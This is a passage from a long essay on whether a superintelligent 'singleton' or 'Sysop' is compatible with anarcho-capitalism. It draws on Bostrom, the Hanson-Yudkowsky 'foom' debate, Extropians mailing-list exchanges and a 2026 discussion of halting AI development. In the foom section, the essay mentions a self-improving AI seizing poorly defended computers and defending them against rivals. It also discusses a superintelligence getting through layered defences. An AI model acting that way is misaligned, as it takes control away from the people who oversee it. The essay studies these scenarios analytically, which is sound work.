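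Bostrom, who thought a singleton likely and saw large benefits in a good one, described its main drawback in 2005. States can turn bad too, he wrote, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When a single state stagnates or ruins its economy, several things limit the damage:

- Other states overtake it, or invade or intervene.
- Some of its people emigrate.
- Technology and science from elsewhere gradually reach it.
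- More successful societies give its people a model for reform or revolution.

Some three million people had left East Germany by 1961, many of those who stayed could watch West German television, and in 1990 the country joined its richer neighbour. People living under a bad singleton would have no neighbouring state to move to, compare it with or join, so the singleton would lack the kind of correction that customers in Friedman's system provide when they leave a bad protection agency.

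Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep many different societies inside itself. This would help if one society went wrong, but not if the singleton did, and a bad singleton would have little reason to keep them. Atkins's assurance that a Friendly AI could change its mind has the same limit, because it relies on the AI's own judgement, which may be what has failed. Bostrom also mentioned the cost of extra bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while others could still resist, but added that trying to prevent one could also be costly and risky.

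### Whether one project can pull far ahead

People may not get to weigh these drawbacks, because a project that gets far enough ahead of all the others can impose a singleton whether or not anyone else thinks that wise. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which collects the posts, describes the question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom".

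Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are each useful for improving the others. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own developers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement do happen, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

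Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson thought a small team can't get far by itself because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think that Engelbart had missed some key insight.

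Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. One of the most important was how much competitors can learn about each other's work. Early life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival form, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily between competitors. He expected this trend to continue, making it less likely that one project would dominate the next big innovation.

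Yudkowsky accepted the factors on Hanson's list but put most weight on how gains build on themselves. He added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. A better computer mouse makes its inventor slightly more productive, but each improvement to a mind makes the next one easier, as he had told den Otter in 2000. Yudkowsky thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart, who invented the mouse, didn't. He expected that a self-improving AI could pull away in the same way, and pointed out that one AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

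Neither historical example closely resembles the case in dispute. Engelbart's tools still depended on human researchers, who did not get smarter. Human brains did become much more capable than those of other animals, but chimpanzees could not learn the design and copy it.

Secrecy would help a leader. A developer that kept its best AIs for its own use would be following UberTool's plan and would reduce the leaks Hanson was counting on.

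A small gap can also become a large one without the follower losing any time. Suppose two projects move along the same path, three months apart. The leader's advantage depends on how fast both are improving:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Year | 19 percent |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | about 8,000 times |

Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens once improvement becomes very fast, so a close race between developers before then would fit both views. If AIs took over more and more of the research and the leaders still stayed close together, that would count somewhat against his prediction.

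### The January 2026 discussion

More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More discussed the subject again online on 9 January 2026. In her invitation in *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) described the four as longtime friends with different views. Yudkowsky wanted a global halt to AI development, while More favoured progress guided by informed risk-taking. Vita-More thought people should adapt and evolve along with the machines.

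Yudkowsky once wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, but now thinks that everyone will die if anybody builds one with present methods. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account of the recording by a viewer who sides with the transhumanists, reports that he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, adds that Vita-More had asked him how he would deal with bad actors, and that he gave North Korea as an example.

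According to the same summary, Sandberg thought that treaties had more force than people realise, but that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which require huge enrichment plants. AI systems keep getting smaller and more efficient. Max More objected that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. He also doubted that several AIs with different origins and training would all turn against people in the same way.

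The alternative was the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of defence has holes but few dangers get through all of them. Mindplex credits this model to Yudkowsky's opponents as a group, and Stellar Moments credits it to Sandberg. If five independent layers each stop nine dangers out of ten, one in 100,000 gets through. Over 100,000 attempts, though, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful if a superintelligence is looking for a way through.

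Sandberg was more specific than he had been in 2001 about where central control is necessary. He said nuclear weapons need it, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers can keep computer viruses in check without it. He placed AI between the two.

Mark Miller, who coined "nanarchy", objects to a ban for a different reason. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes a four-hour conversation in which Miller told Yudkowsky that a pause would make a superintelligent singleton more likely, which Miller considers the greatest danger. This could happen if a secret project broke the ban and had no rivals close behind it. To prevent this, Yudkowsky's treaty would have to catch every such project, which would require the monitoring that Sandberg expects to become harder and the control that More fears.

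Yudkowsky did have "some hope" for making humans smarter, according to Stellar Moments. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of their number, watch what happened, and continue with great care. In 2000 he had told den Otter that a group of uploads would fight until one of them owned everything. The new plan is safer because only one upload changes at a time and the others can check the result, but it works only if the others can still stop the upload they made smarter.

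## Whether a market society could exist under a singleton

Most of the objections so far concern a singleton that fails, and Sandberg doubted that a Sysop could work at all. But anarcho-capitalists could also object to a singleton that worked as promised, because even a perfect protector would be a single power that its customers could not dismiss. The subject first came up on the list in November 1998, when Bostrom wrote that a singleton could have any of a large number of goals, such as letting humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without coercion.

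Peter McCluskey called this "Noncoercive world government", and thought the words sounded odd together because it is hard to satisfy all of one's desires. Bostrom replied on 29 November that people can be free of coercion without getting everything they want. If people lived as uploads, he wrote, a singleton could arrange their world so that they physically could not injure each other or steal each other's property. It could also prevent any group from using force to stop others from joining communities of their own.

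A state deters theft by threatening thieves. Bostrom's singleton would have nobody to threaten, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as theft. If one upload copies another's memories, the victim still has them, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the copier stole anything. Friedman's agencies would bargain over that question, while the singleton or its designers would have to answer it for everyone.

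In his later paper, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent singleton could be "virtually undetectable" in its inhabitants' daily lives, perhaps enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. He thought it a mistake to assume that every singleton would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity or a tendency to expand their own powers. This answers the fear that a singleton would meddle, but people can also fail to notice a limit because they never test it, as someone who never tries to emigrate may not know that the border is closed.

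### A free society that nobody may end

In August 2001 the list argued about "libertarian societies as unicorn". A poster called Reason argued that a truly libertarian society can't exist, because someone has to coerce the people who would set up a different system. Atkins suggested that the Sysop Scenario might escape this paradox. Eugene Leitl said he much preferred the Santa scenario, with reindeer and elves. Reason took the suggestion more seriously, but answered that the Sysop would simply do the coercing itself. It could keep libertarian communities going, Reason wrote, by altering their members' minds or by stopping each drift away from liberty as it happened.

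Atkins denied that the Sysop would force anything on anyone. He said that some people might form governments inside it and others might ignore them. Reason then asked what would happen if a group used its freedom to dismantle the Sysop and set up a system with no freedom. He wrote that the Sysop could stop them only by force, and that a society its members are not free to destroy is not truly libertarian. Atkins agreed that the Sysop would stop them, but said it would coerce them only because they had tried to coerce somebody else.

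Atkins was right by the anarcho-capitalists' own principles. Rothbard forbade people to initiate force but allowed them to use it in defence, so a protection agency could fight off slavers without betraying its customers' liberty. Reason's definition rules out every libertarian society only because it counts the power to enslave others as a freedom.

Neither man considered a group that wants to end the Sysop's rule over itself without attacking anybody, perhaps to choose a different protector or to have none. Atkins said that people could get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this was "the most Friendly action", but a customer can leave a protection agency without having to convince it first.

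### Freedom of action and control of property

Yudkowsky thought that people under a Sysop would lose nothing worth having unless they wanted to infringe the rights of others. On 15 March 2000 he told den Otter that he was measuring freedom by the actions available to a person. By that measure, he argued, people inside a Sysop would be no less free than in a universe where other Powers had their own physically inviolable territories.

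A year earlier, in February 1999, Yudkowsky had defined freedom differently, as the ability to make choices based on knowledge. In his view, a government violates this freedom when it coerces him to serve ends that a small group of other people think right, and he did not accept that calling themselves a government gave those people any special moral rights. On this definition, freedom depends on who makes the decision as well as on how many actions remain open.

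Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected on grounds of property. Yudkowsky had said that people would own their "computronium", matter arranged for computing, but that the Sysop's interface would return an error if they tried to use that matter to violate someone's rights. Worley answered that his own nanobots would have built his computronium, so nobody else should be able to stop him from using it. He hoped that most of the list already accepted that "anarchy results in optimization", and said he would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage. He called the present a cage with spikes pointing inwards, and thought either alternative would be better.

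Yudkowsky's "Standing Challenge" to such critics was to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but a Sysop would forbid. He did not accept intangible answers, such as having nanobots fully under one's own control. This rule excludes Worley's complaint by definition. A tenant may be allowed to do everything an owner could, but he is still not the owner, because the landlord can change the terms. Yudkowsky had told sayke in 2000 that nobody has personal control over his quarks, neurons or environment anyway. But a Sysop, unlike quarks, could decide to withdraw a permission.

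### Motives and physical laws

In his December 2001 message to SL4, Yudkowsky illustrated his comparison between a superintelligence's motives and physical law. He wrote that if the Sysop has no interest in people's sex lives, their midnight assignations might as well be too far away for any signal to reach it.

He compared this with Worley's "Unix Scenario", named after an operating system whose "root" account has power over everything on the machine. In this scenario root is not conscious, so there is no mind for anyone to distrust. Reality follows rules that don't permit one person to harm another. Yudkowsky thought this would be easier for people to accept but less likely to happen. He asked what difference it made, "except to human psychology", whether a mind or a rule prevented the harm.

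Unlike a fixed rule, a mind can reconsider, as Atkins had said a Friendly AI might, but it can also use judgement. A rule that allows every transfer the owner agrees to would also allow a sale that the buyer obtained by lying. An anarcho-capitalist who distrusts rulers has some reason to prefer the Unix Scenario, but he would have to accept its mistakes. Somebody would also have written the rules, and nobody could revise them through a market afterwards.

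Yudkowsky sent this defence to the Extropians six minutes after telling them to consider the Sysop Scenario junked. In the earlier message, he wrote in capitals that the scenario had nothing to do with Friendly AI, his institute or the Singularity, the expected arrival of minds smarter than humans. He said it was one possible outcome, given certain assumptions. He was answering Robert Bradbury, who had described people depending on favours from "overlord(s)".

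He withdrew no argument in either message, so "junked" expressed exasperation rather than a retraction. By December 2001, though, he thought the scenario was worth discussing only to show that the danger of war between transhumans had at least one possible solution.

Yudkowsky seems to have kept using the same reasoning. A May 2002 post, evidently his, discusses an "intelligent substrate" that could respect people's wishes by obeying some requests and refusing others, usually without having to correct anything. In June, an opponent called absolute enforcement intrinsically evil, and Yudkowsky evidently replied, "Are the laws of physics intrinsically evil?"

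### Leaving the Sysop

On 15 March 2001 Jim Fehlinger took up the Standing Challenge by asking whether a person could split off his own universe, with direct control of his own computronium, and leave the Sysop and everyone else for good. He also asked whether that person could take a friend, and whether all the clients could decide unanimously to abandon the Sysop.

Yudkowsky replied two hours later with his offer of a lifeboat, and added that torture and child abuse might then return. Fehlinger's three questions appear at the end of Yudkowsky's message, unanswered. Fehlinger was asking about people who simply wanted to leave, but the lifeboat was for people whose Sysop had already failed them.

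Another exchange that night suggests what the answer would have been. Justin Corwin asked why he couldn't just run from the Sysop's space. Yudkowsky asked what he would use for a starship, since all the matter in the solar system would be "SysopMatter", and so would anything Corwin built at Centauri with tools he had brought along. Probably only unmodified biological bodies could do without it. The control would normally stay invisible until somebody tried to harm another person without that person's consent.

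There is a serious reason to follow the ship, since a colony without a Sysop could torture its own people or attack everyone else. But if the Sysop follows, people can never leave its jurisdiction, however far they travel. The hardest case for Yudkowsky is Fehlinger's pair of friends, who both want to go and can't come back to hurt anyone if they leave for good. The remaining reason to stop them is what they might do to people they create later.

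Corwin had also raised that problem. He wanted to simulate some roughly human-level minds for a game theory experiment that would hurt most of them, and then delete them. Yudkowsky told him to run the simulation more coarsely, so that no "citizens" formed. The Sysop would thus decide who counts as a person, which is one of the most important questions in law, and no agency could offer its customers a different answer.

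### Two agencies and one Sysop

Nobody in these exchanges worked through a dispute between protection agencies under a Sysop, so this case is hypothetical. Ann lends Bob some computronium for a year, and Bob runs part of his mind on it. Ann's agency promises its customers that they can repossess whatever a borrower fails to return. Bob's agency promises that nobody will switch off hardware its customers are running on. When the year ends, Bob refuses to return the computronium.

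Without a singleton, the cost of fighting would push the agencies towards a court. Under a Sysop they can't fight at all. Ann's agency can't even send someone to collect the hardware unless the Sysop lets it. The outcome depends on which rule the Sysop follows:

| The Sysop's rule | Who gets the hardware | What the agencies can still sell |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any transfer that the present holder opposes | Bob | Blacklists and advice on whom to trust |
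| Carry out the verdict of a court that both sides accepted beforehand | Whoever wins in court, or Bob if they accepted no court | Law and arbitration |
| Judge the claims itself | Whoever the Sysop thinks is right | Advice on what the Sysop will decide |

A market in law could do well under the second rule. Agencies would compete to offer better courts and contracts, and the Sysop would enforce the courts' judgments. The market might even work better than it would without a ruler, because no agency could hold its customers by force or destroy a new competitor. Agencies would then find it harder to combine into a state, which Hanson's anti-trust rules were meant to prevent.

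But the Sysop would still have the final say. If Bob claims that he never accepted the court, or that Ann's agency deceived him, the Sysop has to decide whether he is telling the truth. It also has to decide whether a promise he made a year ago still binds him when keeping it would switch off part of his mind. If the Sysop stayed out, Bob would keep the hardware, so staying out would favor him.

Either of them could change agencies, and more safely than in Friedman's world, but neither could take the case beyond the Sysop. Each had agreed to a contract with an agency, and perhaps to a court, but not to the Sysop, unless its builders had asked everyone first. Yudkowsky's plan did not depend on their asking.

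### What Rothbard and Friedman would have to conclude

A Sysop could avoid one of the two features in Rothbard's definition of a state, coerced income, by running on unclaimed matter. It could not avoid the other, a forced monopoly of defence, because Ann can't hire a defender who acts independently of the Sysop, even one who would never attack anybody. The Sysop is therefore a state by Rothbard's standard, however little it does. Bell had made a similar point about governments that contract out their police.

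Rothbard would have objected less to the law itself, since a Sysop would enforce something close to his fixed legal code. He would have objected to the Sysop's monopoly and, like Worley, to its taking control of matter that people already owned.

Friedman judged by results, and here the results are assumed to be good. Nobody suffers assault or pays for defence, and under the second rule courts compete for customers. His system would also let people bargain over the basic rules, as in his example of capital punishment, but under a Sysop nobody could bargain in this way over who counts as a citizen.

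Friedman's agencies also have to behave well to keep their customers, whereas the Sysop behaves well only because it wants to. Someone who accepts Friedman's standard could welcome a Sysop he knew would work, but Friedman's argument gives him no reason to expect one to work.

One kind of singleton Bostrom described might satisfy both men. His 2005 paper describes a moral code that tells people to treat those who follow it better than those who don't. Once enough people follow it, the rest may find it in their interest to join. Rothbard could accept this, since refusing to deal with someone is not force. If all the world's agencies followed such a code, boycotted anyone who broke it and joined forces only against attackers, they could form a singleton with no ruler above them.

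But the code would have to require more than non-aggression. A wasteful race to the stars involves no aggression, so a ban on aggression alone would not stop it, and Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve such problems. A boycott also has no effect on a superintelligence that needs nothing from anyone else. This kind of singleton could last only if power was already divided fairly evenly, which Yudkowsky thought impossible.

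### Whether the singleton's origin matters

An anarcho-capitalist would reject a singleton that began with the kind of conquest Yudkowsky had once wanted from Zyvex. But a single power might also arise peacefully. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that customers would move to whichever agency won its disputes, until one agency or federation dominated a territory. It would then forbid outsiders to use unreliable methods of justice against its customers. Nozick thought that anyone had the right to impose such a ban, but that only the dominant agency could enforce it effectively. The agency would owe the outsiders compensation, and the cheapest way to compensate them would be to protect them too. The result would be a minimal state that arose without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights.

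Other critics of anarcho-capitalism argue that costs would lead to a monopoly. Suppose an agency spends 50 dollars on a dispute between two of its own customers and 200 dollars on one that involves another agency. If disputes arise at random, an agency with 60 percent of the customers spends an average of 110 dollars per dispute, while a rival with the other 40 percent spends 140. The larger agency can charge less, so it attracts more customers and its costs fall further. On Earth, where many disputes are between neighbours, this might produce local monopolies, and people could still move between them. Uploads might deal with anyone anywhere, so one agency could end up serving them all.

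A Sysop might begin as a firm that everyone freely hired, but the anarcho-capitalist Roy Childs's reply to Nozick implies that this peaceful origin would not excuse what it did later. "The Invisible Hand Strikes Back" (1977) imagines a new agency that uses exactly the same procedures as the dominant one. The dominant agency can't call those procedures unreliable, so it has no grounds for banning its rival. Its monopoly can dissolve if it lets the rival compete, and if it suppresses the rival, it violates rights as any other state does. By this reasoning, the Sysop would become a state when it first refused to let a peaceful customer leave, and people born after it was hired would never have hired it themselves.

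Childs's argument works less well against a Sysop than against a human agency. Two human agencies with the same procedures can share a city, but if Yudkowsky was right that attack beats defence among superintelligences, a second, independent Sysop would endanger everyone whatever procedures it followed. Under Nozick's theory, the first Sysop could forbid the second and compensate the people who wanted it. Rothbard did not allow force against people just because they might do harm, so a Sysop following his rule would have to wait for an actual threat, and by then it might be too late to stop it.

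In "War, Peace, and the State" (1963), Rothbard condemned nuclear weapons because nobody can aim them only at the guilty. His followers might look for an exception there, but it would not cover a superintelligence, which could presumably aim very precisely.
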